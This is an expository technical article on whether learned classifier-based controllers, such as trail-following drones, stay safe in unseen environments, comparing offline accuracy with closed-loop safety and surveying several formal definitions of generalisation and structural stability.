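# Generalisation of learned controllers to unseen environments: definitions and safety guarantees for closed-loop systems

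## How a classifier controls a system, and why its accuracy does not settle safety

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into inputs to it. A thermostat, for example, turns a temperature into "heater on" or "heater off". Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from a model of the system. A learned controller gets its rule from data instead, so it can steer a robot by camera even though nobody can write down how the image depends on the robot's position. But the data come from particular places, and the robot will usually work in others. Whether it still behaves well there is the problem of generalisation to unseen environments. For a robot that can collide with things, behaving well includes being safe.

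A thermostat and a robot both operate in closed loops, because their control actions depend on measurements that their earlier actions helped to produce. For example, a heater warms the room, which changes the next temperature reading. Trained models are usually judged by counting their mistakes on examples held back from training, but this count is much less informative for a closed loop than it seems. A controller can get 99% of the examples right and still let the system leave the safe region, while another can get nearly half of them wrong and keep the system inside forever.

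### From image to steering command

An early example is *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails* (Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues, 2016), which describes a network trained to tell from an image which way a trail runs. The network matched the accuracy of people on the same task, and the paper reports preliminary flights of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) on unseen trails. *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks* (Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues, 2017), which builds on the same data, reports that the images were taken on hikes in the Swiss Alps with three head-mounted cameras, one aimed straight ahead and the others 30 degrees to either side. An image from the left-hand camera shows what a drone would record after swinging too far left, so it can be labelled "turn right" automatically.

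Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu, in *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control With Safety In Mind*, give the general form of such a machine, which they call a classifier-in-the-loop system. It has these parts:

- The state x is the short list of numbers that determines how the system moves next. For the drone, it consists of the heading ψ relative to the trail and the sideways offset d from the trail's centre line.
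- The measurement y is whatever the sensor delivers, here an image with thousands of pixel values.
- The sensor map H gives the measurement that each state produces, y = H(x). Nobody knows it as a formula.
- The classifier C assigns each measurement one label, b = C(y), from a finite set: "go straight", "turn left", "turn right".
- Each label has a control law g_b, which supplies the control input u = g_b(y). In the simplest case this is a constant, such as a fixed forward speed for "go straight" and a fixed turning rate for each turn.

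The input u changes the state x according to the dynamics, dx/dt = f(x, u). The new state produces a new measurement, and the cycle repeats without any step that estimates x.

The classifier receives only images, but composing it with the sensor map gives every state x a label, C(H(x)). These labels divide the state space into regions, each with one control law. The boundaries between regions are the switching surfaces, where the control jumps. Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu (2019) argued in *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control* that training a classifier for control amounts to placing these surfaces. A low training loss need not indicate anything about how the resulting closed loop behaves.

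### Environments and safe sets

An environment consists of the dynamics f, the sensor map H and the set U of unsafe states that the controller faces in one deployment. A steady wind or a heavier battery changes f. Low sun, snow or a scratched lens changes H, so a drone in the same position gets a different image. A fallen trunk changes U, though it may alter very few pixels.

Real changes can affect the dynamics as well as the pictures. A trail with sharper bends changes both, because heading and offset are relative to the trail. In the model of Poonawala and colleagues, when the drone flies straight ahead at speed v along a path of curvature ρ, its heading drifts at the rate vρ cos ψ / (1 + ρd), which is zero only where the path is straight. Writing y = H(x) also assumes that the surroundings stay still or change slowly, so that the same state keeps producing the same measurement.

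A definition of safety must cover all future times. A set S of states is invariant if no trajectory that starts in S ever leaves it, that is, if x(t₀) in S implies x(t) in S for all later t. The loop is safe when it starts inside an invariant set that contains no unsafe state. Invariance is a worst-case property, since a single trajectory that leaves S violates it. A safe loop need not be useful. For example, a drone that turns on the spot indefinitely is safe in this sense.

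### A system with one state variable

As an example, a vehicle moves along a line. Its position x follows dx/dt = u + w, where u is the control and w is a constant push from outside, such as wind. The safe set runs from −1 to 1. The classifier labels the vehicle's position "right" or "left", and the control is u = −1 when the label is "right" and u = +1 when it is "left". In the simplest version, the label changes at a single point s, so it is "right" when x is greater than s and "left" otherwise.

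In the training environment, w = 0 and s = 0, so all labels are correct and the vehicle heads for the middle at unit speed from any starting point. The push w is part of the dynamics, and the unsafe set begins at the ends, ±1. The switching point s depends on both the sensor map and the classifier. If every reading shifts by some amount, the switching point of an unchanged classifier shifts by the same amount.

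Now let s = 0.9. The classifier mislabels every state between 0 and 0.9, which is 45% of the safe set, since the set has length 2. The set is still invariant, because the vehicle moves left at x = 1 and right at x = −1. From anywhere in between, it travels to 0.9 and stays there. This is a poor result if the goal was to reach the middle, but the vehicle never leaves the safe set.

Another classifier is right everywhere except beyond x = 0.98, where it mislabels a strip of length 0.02, or 1% of the safe set. Inside the strip the vehicle drives outwards. If it starts at 0.99, it leaves the safe set after 0.01 units of time, so the set is no longer invariant.

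In still air, a vehicle that starts to the left of 0.98 returns to the middle and never enters the strip, so a slightly smaller interval, say from −0.97 to 0.97, is still invariant. But if a brief gust carries the vehicle from 0.95 to 0.99, it now exits, whereas the correct classifier would have brought it back.

A classifier keeps the set invariant if its labels are correct near the two ends, even if it is wrong about the other 99% of the states. If it is wrong in a strip at either end, the set is no longer invariant, even if every other label is correct. Accuracy averages over the whole set, so it gives almost no weight to the labels near the ends.

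### Why held-out examples do not describe the loop

The averaging would do less harm if the test examples came from the states the controller will visit. The usual estimate of a classifier's error instead assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each comes independently from the same process. Poonawala and colleagues point out that this assumption fails once the classifier's output feeds back into the system.

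The errors are not independent, because consecutive images from a drone are nearly the same, and a network that mislabels one will probably mislabel the next thirty. If the vehicle on the line got a wrong label 1% of the time, at random moments, its average velocity to the right of centre would be −0.98 instead of −1, a barely noticeable change. If the same 1% were concentrated in one place, the vehicle could leave the safe region there.

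The distribution changes too, because the labels determine which states the system reaches. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, gives this as its first reason why offline and closed-loop tests of self-driving systems disagree. The offline test scores a policy on the states an expert drove through, while the closed-loop test scores it on the states the policy itself reaches.

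The vehicle on the line shows how large the effect can be. A test set could be made by starting the vehicle at positions spread evenly over the safe set, having a correct controller drive it back to 0 each time, and recording its position at regular intervals until it arrives. Only runs that start beyond 0.98 contribute positions in that strip, and they leave it at once, so the strip contains just 0.02% of the recorded positions. The unsafe classifier would score 99.98% on this test set, while the safe classifier with s = 0.9 would get about half the examples wrong.

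### Correct labels, and a collision anyway

Real drones show a similar mismatch. Smolyanskiy and colleagues at NVIDIA compared five networks for trail following. They measured each network's accuracy on held-out images from the Swiss trails, then used it to fly a drone along the same 250 m trail in the Pacific Northwest. They recorded its "autonomy", the share of the time in which no human had to take over to prevent a collision.

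| Network | Accuracy on images | Autonomy in flight |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 88% |
| SqueezeNet | 86% | 98% |
| TrailNet | 84% | 100% |
| Reduced AlexNet | 81% | 97% |
| Network of Giusti and colleagues, rebuilt | 79% | 80% |

ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, was the most accurate by six points but ranked fourth in flight. TrailNet, the group's own design, was the only network to fly the whole trail autonomously. This suggests that classification accuracy does not reliably predict flight performance, but there was only one trail, and the networks also differed in size, loss function and speed. The images came from Switzerland and the flights took place in America, so part of the mismatch between accuracy and flight performance may come from the change of environment rather than from feedback.

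The group noticed a problem with the three-label design, in which the labels describe only the drone's heading. If the drone flies parallel to the trail but close to its edge, the correct label is "go straight", and the drone eventually hits a branch. This can happen without any classifier error because the labels contain no information about the drone's offset from the centre of the trail. The group had to add three offset labels (shifted left, centred, shifted right) before the drone followed trails reliably.

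Poonawala and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation, with a quadrotor that follows a canyon. The safe set allowed an offset of up to 0.5 m and a heading of up to 90 degrees either way. Their labelled data imitated the forest-trail data: every labelled state lay on the centre line, with a heading of −30, 0 or 30 degrees. They trained two classifiers of the state, requiring both to label every example correctly, and converted each into a classifier of laser-scanner readings. The first had no other requirement. Its switching surfaces depended on heading alone, the offset grew, and the drone left the safe set. The second, which was just as accurate on the labelled states, also had to satisfy constraints that make the safe set invariant, and its drone stayed inside.

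### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise a system

The gap can occur without labels, cameras or a change of environment. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, found it in networks that compute a numerical control input from a perfectly known state. The networks had to bring a simulated system with 64 state variables and two control inputs to rest. The system comes from a version of Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) that is unstable without control.

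They computed the optimal control from many random starting states, then trained networks to reproduce it. The training sets held 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 trajectories, and they ran ten trials at each size, with new data and new initial weights every time. The offline test compared a network's output with the optimal control at 66,060 points from 400 new trajectories. For the closed-loop test, they ran each controller from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region and looked at the worst final state.

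Ordinary networks needed high accuracy to stabilise the system at all, and stability improved with accuracy on average. But some very accurate networks still failed, and the group calls the fraction that failed despite good test accuracy "surprisingly large". In one failure, the state tracked the optimal trajectory closely until about t = 15 and then became unstable. The group also proposed two designs that add a network to a linear quadratic regulator, the classical optimal controller for a linear approximation of the system near its target. Every controller with these designs stabilised the system, including those with very low test accuracy.

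Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Let δ be the network's largest control error anywhere in a ball around the target. If δ lies below a certain threshold, trajectories that start close enough to the target end up near it and remain there. A test set, however, yields only δ_N, the largest error among N sampled points, which can be smaller than δ. For independent samples,

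Pr(δ > δ_N + ε) = [Pr(δ − g(x) > ε)]^N,

where g(x) is the error at a randomly drawn state x. The bracket is less than 1, so enough samples will find the worst region in the end. In 64 dimensions "enough" may be a great many. If the region with the worst errors fills one millionth of the volume, 66,060 independent uniform samples miss it with a probability of about 94%. (The actual test points came from whole trajectories and were not independent, so the formula does not apply to them as it stands.) The group presents the result as qualitative, since in practice the threshold and the true δ are both hard to obtain.

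This route is even harder for classifiers. A network with numerical output can be slightly wrong everywhere and still be safe, because its δ is small. A wrong label, however, replaces one control law with another. In the one-dimensional example, the control is off by 2 at every mislabelled state and exact everywhere else, so δ is 2 for both the safe classifier with s = 0.9 and the unsafe one. To distinguish them, we have to check where the errors occur.

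### Measurements from 2026

Work on larger systems finds the same gap, but some offline scores predict closed-loop performance much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the published results of eight driving methods on an offline benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's aggregate score predicted the closed-loop driving score rather well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods ranked differently on the two. The correlation for its collision component was only 0.45, which with eight methods is not distinguishable from no relationship. The closed-loop driving score also penalises slowness, so this result does not test how well the component predicts collisions. According to the same paper, earlier work had found no reliable correlation for the traditional measures, which average the distance between a planned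 path and the recorded one.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, studied how errors develop in simulated robot arms on twelve manipulation tasks, ten of which had a trained policy to test in closed loop. At each sampled state, he disturbed one action by an amount typical of the policy's error on held-out demonstrations, then measured whether the deviation grew or shrank over the next 24 steps while the policy kept correcting. Between 3 and 88 states per task counted as confidently stable, meaning that the deviation at least halved, while hundreds did not. Many of those other states showed no clear trend in either direction, which is not the same as failure, and the paper is a preprint by a single researcher. Still, it is evidence against assuming that feedback will correct the small errors measured in an offline test.

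In imitation learning, where a robot learns from demonstrations, selecting a controller by its offline score can even lead to the wrong choice. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites the robomimic study, in which the training checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best checkpoint. It also cites a finding that offline error correlates better with success when computed only on the segments of a demonstration that are critical to the task. This fits the example of the vehicle on the line, where only the labels near the ends matter. However, computing the error this way requires knowing which segments are critical, and those may differ in a new environment.

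## What it can mean for a closed loop to generalise

The claim that a controller "works in new environments" is incomplete unless it specifies which environments and how many failures among them are acceptable. Some definitions of generalisation range over environments, while others compare trajectories or training sets. A controller can satisfy one definition and fail another.

Below, the classifier and the control laws stay fixed after training. E₀ is the training environment, and Safe(E) means that a chosen set contains no unsafe states and the controller keeps it invariant in environment E.

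### Every environment close to the training one

Poonawala and Topcu (2017), in *Robustness of classifier-in-the-loop control systems*, introduced a notion of generalisation for classifier-in-the-loop systems that covers small changes of the vector fields. A vector field gives the velocity of the state at every point, and these systems have one for each label. Applied to safety, the definition reads:

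There is an ε > 0 such that Safe(E) holds for every environment E whose vector fields lie within ε of those of E₀.

The definition requires only that some ε exists, so it covers both a controller that tolerates a change of at most one millionth and one that tolerates a storm. Poonawala and colleagues later described the 2017 guarantees as qualitative, since they rest on structural stability, the property that every sufficiently small change in the dynamics preserves the qualitative pattern of trajectories. Judging whether a particular wind is too strong also requires a numerical safety margin. Battistelli and Tesi (2018), in *Classification for Dynamical Systems*, call the approach a sensitivity-type analysis and add that nobody had yet explored how to handle more general forms of uncertainty.

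A useful definition of "within" has to measure separately how much each label's vector field changes and how far the switching surfaces move. The velocity of the vehicle on a line is its control (−1 to the right of the switching point s, +1 to the left) plus the push w. A push of 0.1 changes both vector fields by 0.1. A sensor fault that moves s from 0 to 0.01 changes neither field, but between 0 and 0.01 the vehicle now moves right instead of left, so its velocity there changes by 2. If distance means the largest change in the loop's velocity, this small shift counts as much as reversing the control everywhere.

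*Robust Inference and Verification of Temporal Logic Classifier-in-the-loop Systems* (2020) quantifies a different kind of neighbourhood. Its classifiers consist of formulas in a temporal logic (a language for statements about how a signal evolves over time), each paired with a control input. The first condition applies to every environment signal within a distance δ_e of a training signal. If a formula is true of such a signal at some moment, its input must lie within ε of the input that the training data contain for that moment. The second condition, coverage, requires that at least one formula always applies. Both conditions restrict the inputs, but they do not by themselves ensure that the state stays in a safe set, because the dynamics may magnify a difference of ε.

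### Every environment in a given family

The worst-case definition replaces the unspecified neighbourhood with a family F that somebody has written down:

Safe(E) holds for every environment E in F.

The worst-case definition uses no probabilities, and a single bad environment in F is enough to violate it. It implies the neighbourhood definition if F contains every environment within some positive distance of E₀, but otherwise it may not. Suppose the push comes from a fan that gives w = 1 at full power. The fan ran at full power during training, and F contains every push from 0 to 1. At full power, control and push cancel when the vehicle is to the right of s, so the vehicle stands still there and never leaves the safe set. The controller is safe for all of F. But a push slightly above 1, such as 1.001, would slowly carry the vehicle out of the safe set, so the controller is not safe throughout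 any neighbourhood of the training environment.

Specifying F is difficult for real environments. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) observe in *PAC-Bayes Control* that engineers can often obtain uncertainty models for a robot's dynamics or measurements by fitting them to recorded behaviour, but they consider it unrealistic to assume such a model for the shape of the surroundings, such as all the ways trees can stand in a forest. Some planners avoid the problem by keeping in reserve an emergency manoeuvre that always succeeds, such as stopping or circling, but according to Majumdar and colleagues this can make the robot extremely conservative. Other methods assume that obstacles are far apart, which is rarely true in real environments.

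When a family is available, a differential inclusion can represent it by giving a set of possible velocities at each state instead of one. If the push on the vehicle can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the vehicle's velocity to the right of s can be anywhere between −1.5 and −0.5. Poonawala and colleagues use such models for classifier-in-the-loop systems and look for properties that hold along every trajectory the model allows.

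This proves more than the definition requires, because the velocity may take a different value from the set at every moment, so the result covers gusting winds as well as constant ones. Allowing this variation can also make a proof fail unnecessarily. Poonawala and colleagues point out that the model may contain far too many trajectories, some of which violate the property even though a tighter model would satisfy it. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the controller is dangerous.

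### The average environment

Majumdar and colleagues assume that environments come from a distribution D, which may be unknown, and that the designer has N training environments drawn independently from it, so no one needs to describe the family. An environment can include obstacles, gusts of wind and objects to grasp, and it affects both the dynamics and the sensor map.

A cost C(E) between 0 and 1 records how badly a controller does when it runs in E for a fixed time T. With a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the collision rate. The distributional guarantee then reads:

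With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the training environments, the average of C(E) over D is at most c.

The number c depends on the training environments and can be computed using, for example, PAC-Bayes bounds, which come from the theory of generalisation in machine learning. Because the bound is on an average, the controller can fail in some environments even when the bound is true. Separately, α is the probability that the training environments were so unrepresentative that the bound is false.

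This definition requires less knowledge than the worst-case one, but the designer must be able to compute the cost in each training environment, usually by simulation, and the next environment must come from D too. A bound of c = 0.05 also doesn't specify where the failures occur, so they could be scattered or could include every snowy day of the year.

The result also depends on the fixed time T. With s = 0 and a push of 1.2, the vehicle drifts outwards at speed 0.2 when it is to the right of 0, so it needs 5 units of time to get from the middle to the end of the safe set. A trial of 3 units would count as a success.

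### Three controllers for one vehicle

Suppose the vehicle operates in still air and a new camera mounting shifts every switching point by the same amount, anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. To compute the average, we treat all shifts in this range as equally likely, start the vehicle at a random position in the safe set, and run it for 3 units of time. The table compares the correct controller with the two faulty ones introduced earlier.

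| Controller | Neighbourhood | Worst case over all shifts up to 0.3 | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0 | Holds, for shifts below 1 | Holds | 0% |
| Switches at 0.9 | Holds, for shifts below 0.1 | Fails | 33% |
| Switches at 0, wrong beyond 0.98 | Fails without any shift | Fails | 4.3% |

The controller that switches at 0.9 is safe in the training environment and in any environment shifted from it by less than 0.1. But a third of the shifts are 0.1 or more. These move the switching point to the end of the safe set or beyond, so the vehicle leaves the set wherever it starts.

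The controller with the wrong strip fails even without a shift, but its failure rate is much lower than that of the controller that switches at 0.9, because the vehicle leaves the safe set only when it starts in the strip. Shifts above 0.02 push the strip out of the safe set, while a shift of −0.3 widens it to 0.32. The controller with the wrong strip meets a requirement that the average failure rate be at most 5%, and the one that switches at 0.9 does not. However, only the one that switches at 0.9 satisfies the neighbourhood definition.

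Neither ranking is wrong, because the requirements differ. The result also depends on which set must be invariant. If that set is the interval from −0.97 to 0.97, the controller with the wrong strip satisfies the neighbourhood definition, but only for shifts smaller than 0.01.

The average depends just as much on the distribution. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03, the controller that switches at 0.9 fails in about 0.04% of environments instead of 33%, but its worst case over shifts up to 0.3 does not change.

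If a controller is safe in every member of F, its failure rate is zero for any distribution over F. The converse holds only in special cases. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely environments, and the controller either always succeeds or always fails in each. A proof that the failure rate is below 10% then rules out failure altogether, because failing in just one environment would make the rate 10%. With a continuous range of environments, no positive bound on the failure rate is low enough for this argument to work.

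### Trajectories close to those of training

A designer may also compare what the system does in the two environments. Let x(t) be the trajectory in E₀ and x′(t) the trajectory in E from the same initial state. The definition is:

For every initial state in a given set and every time t up to T, the distance between x(t) and x′(t) is at most ε.

Establishing this requires a limit on how much the control can differ between the environments and a limit on how quickly the dynamics magnify that difference. Safety follows if every training trajectory also stays more than ε away from states that are unsafe in the new environment. Without this last condition, a drone could follow its training trajectory perfectly and still hit a trunk that has fallen across the trail.

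Suppose the vehicle starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and the switching point s is 0 in training. The vehicle then heads for 0 and stays at least 0.5 away from both ends of the safe set. If the switching point moves to 0.3, the new trajectory never differs from the training trajectory by more than 0.3, so the vehicle remains between −0.8 and 0.8. If it moves to 0.9, the trajectories end up 0.9 apart. The vehicle is still safe, but the closeness of the trajectories no longer proves it, because the difference exceeds the 0.5 margin.

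Closeness is therefore sufficient for safety when there is enough clearance, but it is not necessary. A drone may pass a tree on the left in training and on the right after a small change in the light, and both flights can be safe even though they are far apart. Classifier-in-the-loop systems are especially prone to this kind of divergence because two nearby states on opposite sides of a switching surface get different control laws.

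The definition preserves more than safety. A trajectory close to a successful one will end near the goal, which invariance alone does not guarantee. Staying close also keeps the system near states for which there are data. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, writes a learned control law as the intended law plus an error e(y). The error enters the next state, which creates a risk of circular reasoning, because the error is small only if the trajectory stays near the data, which itself requires a small error. A proof has to go forward in time and show that there is no first time at which the trajectory leaves the region where the error bound holds.

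### Replacing one training sample

Algorithmic stability is a property of a training procedure, whereas the definitions so far apply to a finished controller. A procedure is stable in this sense if replacing any one of its N training samples changes the outcome only a little. Fabiani analyses what happens to this property when the trained map operates inside a loop. In discrete time, with steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the loop is

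x_{k+1} = A x_k + B Φ(y_k, Z).

Here A and B are fixed matrices, y_k is the measurement, Φ is the learned map from measurements to controls, and Z is the training set. Its N samples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Now replace one sample with a fresh draw from the same distribution, which gives the set Z′, and train again. Run both controllers from the same initial state for T steps, and call their final states x_T and x′_T. A loss ℓ(x_T, z), which lies between 0 and M, scores the final state against a sample z. The procedure has uniform stability η if

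|ℓ(x_T, z) − ℓ(x′_T, z)| ≤ η

for every training set, every choice of the replaced sample and every z.

Fabiani's main step is to write down how the difference between the two runs, Δ_k = x_k − x′_k, develops. He calls the result the sensitivity system:

Δ_{k+1} = A Δ_k + B (ν_k + q_k), where

ν_k = Φ(y_k, Z) − Φ(y′_k, Z) and q_k = Φ(y′_k, Z) − Φ(y′_k, Z′).

The term ν_k is the difference between one controller's outputs at two measurements, so it is zero until the runs have separated. The term q_k is the difference between the two controllers' outputs at the same measurement, so it is the direct effect of replacing a sample. Fabiani treats q_k as an external disturbance and uses robust control to bound its consequences.

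He makes two assumptions about the learned map. First, replacing one sample never changes its output by more than ζ_N at any measurement. Second, its output cannot respond arbitrarily to a change of measurement. A limit on its slope is a typical example. The proof then looks for a quadratic function V, at least as large as the squared length of Δ, that satisfies

V(Δ_{k+1}) ≤ θ² V(Δ_k) + γ |q_k|²

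with θ below 1. At every step, part of the old difference disappears and the replaced sample adds at most γζ_N². Both runs start from the same state, so V begins at zero, and adding up the contributions gives V(Δ_T) ≤ γζ_N² / (1 − θ²). If a change of one unit in the final state changes the loss by at most κ, it follows that

η ≤ κ ζ_N G, with G = √(γ / (1 − θ²)).

The factor ζ_N measures how much one sample affects the learned map, and the dynamical gain G measures how much the loop magnifies that effect. Repeating a convex optimisation for different values of θ gives G*, the smallest gain that this method can prove.

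Suppose that the difference starts at zero, and that each step multiplies it by a gain a and adds at most ζ. After 40 steps, the difference is at most about 2ζ if a = 0.5, 40ζ if a = 1, and 443ζ if a = 1.1. The same training procedure can therefore be harmless in one loop and fragile in another. The test based on the quadratic function V is less strict than this recursion, since the difference may grow for a few steps as long as V declines.

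In several common cases, ζ_N is of order 1/N. If the map averages functions of the samples, and the values of those functions never exceed L in size, replacing one sample changes the average by at most 2L/N. If training minimises an average loss plus a penalty of strength μ on large parameters, the bound is 2L/(μN), where L is now a bound on the size of the loss gradient. Kernel ridge regression, which builds a smooth function from bumps centred on the training points, also has a bound of order 1/N.

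Stability matters because it limits the gap between training and fresh samples. Let R be the expected loss on a fresh sample and R̂ the average loss on the training samples. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the training set,

R − R̂ ≤ κζ_N G* + (Nκζ_N G* + M) √(2 ln(1/α) / N).

If ζ_N is of order 1/N, then Nζ_N stays constant and the right-hand side shrinks to zero like 1/√N. For illustration, take M = 1, κζ_N = 1/N, N = 1,000 and α = 0.05. The gap is then at most 0.16 if G* is 1. If G* is 10, the bound rises to 0.86, which is nearly useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

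### A controller trained on 25 to 1,000 samples

Fabiani's control example has two state variables and one control input. Without control, one component of the state grows by 10% per step. A known linear controller, u = −0.55x₁ − 0.85x₂, stabilises the system. An expert adds the nonlinear correction −0.6 tanh(x₁ − x₂), and kernel ridge regression must learn this correction from examples at random states where both variables lie between −2 and 2.

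He trained on N = 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 samples. At each size, he tried 30 replacements of a single sample and recorded the largest resulting change in the learned correction over the training region. He also ran the original and retrained controllers from the state (1.5, −1) for 40 steps and measured the distance between their final states. Both this distance and the change in the correction fell approximately as 1/N.

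This supports the idea that the loop inherits the reduced influence of each sample, but it is a measurement on one small system, and the paper reports no certified gain for it. The expert's exact correction does not permit a proof with θ below 1, because near the origin tanh(x₁ − x₂) is almost equal to x₁ − x₂ and the loop behaves like a linear system whose matrix has rows (1.1, 0.2) and (−1.15, 0.70). The matrix has determinant 1.00 and both eigenvalues have modulus 1, so small differences rotate without shrinking. The bound on ζ_N is also loose here. If the example's regularisation value of 0.001 is the μ of the theorem, the guaranteed limit at 1,000 samples is about 39, although the expert's correction never exceeds 0.6.

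The theory fits classifiers less well than smooth maps. Suppose a procedure sets the vehicle's switching point to the average of N estimates, each between −1 and 1. Replacing one estimate moves the switching point by at most 2/N, and given enough time the vehicle's final position moves by the same amount, so the outcome is stable. But between the old and new switching points, the control changes by 2 no matter how large N is. ζ_N therefore does not shrink as N grows, and the theorem cannot be used to show that the outcome is stable.

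A stable procedure may also produce bad controllers. A procedure that ignores its data and always outputs "drive right" has η = 0, but its vehicle leaves the safe set every time. The bound limits only the gap between R and R̂, so it does not ensure that R̂ is low. The bound is also uninformative if the loss depends only on the final state, as a simple measure of danger would, because R and R̂ are then equal for every procedure.

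The main limitation for unseen environments is that the replacement sample comes from the training distribution and R is an average over that distribution. A and B are also the same in both runs. The result therefore does not cover snow, a heavier battery or a different trail, and algorithmic stability does not by itself imply any of the other definitions.

Part of the argument carries over because the gain G applies to any disturbance that enters where the control does, whatever its cause. If a new environment leaves A and B unchanged and changes the control by at most β at any given state, the final states differ by at most βG. This is a guarantee about closeness of trajectories. But the designer has to know β, and cannot get it from samples of the old environment.

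### Probabilistic theory and worst-case requirements

Battistelli and Tesi write that one would ideally bound a classifier's risk for all possible trajectories of the system and relate that bound to the stability of the loop. They note that this is generally difficult because most theory about how classifiers generalise is probabilistic, while robust stability requires deterministic worst-case bounds.

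Their own results illustrate the difference. They study classifiers that determine which of two linear systems produced a recorded trajectory. If the dynamics are known and the recording is long enough to distinguish the systems, they can construct a classifier that is correct for every non-zero trajectory. For a classifier trained on examples, they bound only the probability of error on a new trajectory from the same distribution. The bound improves as the two systems become easier to tell apart. To their knowledge, correctness on every trajectory was an unsolved problem for the trained classifier. In a simulated test of detecting whether a feedback controller had stopped working, a classifier trained on 50 trajectories of 10 measurements each misclassified about 7% of 1,000 new ones.

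They also connect the 2017 work to supervisory control, an older branch of control theory in which a supervisor chooses among candidate control laws while the system runs. The supervisor scores each law by estimating from the process data how well it can perform, and selects accordingly. Battistelli and Tesi regard the supervisor as a classifier. Control theorists use the term cost detectability for its ability to learn an appropriate law from data even when the process does not match the models behind the candidate laws. Battistelli and Tesi treat this as a measure of the supervisor's generalisation performance, but add that nobody had established a firm theoretical link between such adaptive control and machine learning.

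Unlike a fixed classifier, a supervisor scores laws using data from the environment in which it is operating, so it can abandon a law that performs badly there. But it may have to observe the bad performance first, and for a drone among trees that can be too late. A supervisor is also limited to the laws it has. If the push on the vehicle is 1.2, both "left" and "right" produce motion to the right, so no choice of labels keeps the vehicle in the safe set.

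## When a small change leaves the pattern of motion the same

The neighbourhood definition requires safety under every sufficiently small change of the vector fields. Poonawala and Topcu approached this requirement through structural stability, a concept that Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced for smooth systems in 1937. A structurally stable system keeps the same number of resting points and repeating cycles when its dynamics change slightly, and its trajectories still run between them in the same way. Nobody knows the dynamics of a real machine exactly, so a conclusion drawn from a model is of little use if a slight error in the model makes it false.

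### Small changes and equal patterns

Let F and G be two vector fields on a bounded region K, so that F(x) is the velocity at state x. The C¹ distance between them is

d(F, G) = max |F(x) − G(x)| + max |DF(x) − DG(x)|,

where both maxima run over K. DF(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives, which describes how the velocity varies from one state to its neighbours. Two fields are therefore close only if their velocities and the slopes of those velocities are both close.

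The system dx/dt = −x shows why the slopes matter. It has one equilibrium (a state with zero velocity), at 0. Adding 0.1 sin(100x) changes the velocity by at most 0.1, but it creates six more equilibria because it changes the slope by up to 10. If the slope of the added term stayed between −1 and 1, the velocity would still decrease as x increases, so there would be only one equilibrium.

Two fields F and G are topologically equivalent on K if some homeomorphism h from K to itself carries every trajectory of F onto a trajectory of G and preserves the direction of travel. A homeomorphism is a one-to-one map of K onto itself that is continuous in both directions, so it can stretch and bend K without tearing it. The timing may differ, so a cycle that takes ten seconds can correspond to one that takes twelve.

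The field F is structurally stable if there is a δ > 0 such that every G with d(F, G) < δ is topologically equivalent to F. Andronov and Pontryagin originally used a stronger definition. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever d(F, G) < δ, F and G are topologically equivalent through a homeomorphism h that moves no point by more than ε.

### Smooth systems with two state variables

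Andronov and Pontryagin found exact conditions for the plane. Suppose that K is a disc and that a smooth field F points inwards everywhere on its edge. F is then structurally stable if and only if

- it has finitely many equilibria and periodic orbits, all of them hyperbolic, and
- no trajectory runs from one saddle to another, or from a saddle back to itself.

An equilibrium p is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of DF(p) has zero real part. These real parts are the rates at which small deviations from p grow or shrink. If both are negative, p attracts nearby trajectories, and if both are positive, it repels them. If one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, p is a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. A C¹-small change shifts the eigenvalues only a little, so it cannot change the sign of a nonzero real part.

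An equilibrium may not survive a small change if one of its eigenvalues has real part zero. For example, dx/dt = x² has an equilibrium at 0, where the slope is zero. Adding 0.0001 to the velocity removes the equilibrium, and subtracting 0.0001 replaces it with two, at −0.01 and 0.01. Periodic orbits behave similarly, and one is hyperbolic if each circuit multiplies a small deviation from it by a factor whose size is not 1.

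Saddle connections are ruled out for a different reason. Suppose a controller sets a drone's velocity at each position so that the drone flies around trees. In front of each tree is a saddle, where the drone is balanced between passing on the left and passing on the right. If a trajectory leaving one saddle arrives exactly at the next, any slight breeze will send the drone past the second tree on one side or the other. This changes the pattern of motion, even though both routes may be safe.

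Maurício Peixoto later extended the theory to closed surfaces such as the sphere and the torus, where structural stability also requires that the only recurrent motions are equilibria and periodic orbits. He showed that an arbitrarily small change can make any smooth field on an orientable surface, such as these two, structurally stable. Structural stability is therefore typical in two dimensions, but Stephen Smale found smooth fields in higher dimensions that no sufficiently small change makes structurally stable. A quadrotor usually has twelve state variables, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change, so Peixoto's result does not apply to it.

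### What happens at a switching surface

A classifier-in-the-loop system is not smooth, even in the plane. Its velocity jumps at the switching surface, so DF does not exist there and the C¹ distance is undefined. Its trajectories can also merge, whereas two trajectories of a smooth system never meet in finite time. With s = 0 and w = 0, for example, vehicles that start at −0.5 and 0.5 both reach 0 after half a unit of time and stay together. Pessoa and Sotomayor (2012), in *Stable piecewise polynomial vector fields*, point out that the trajectories of such systems do not always form a flow, the well-behaved family of motions that the classical theory assumes.

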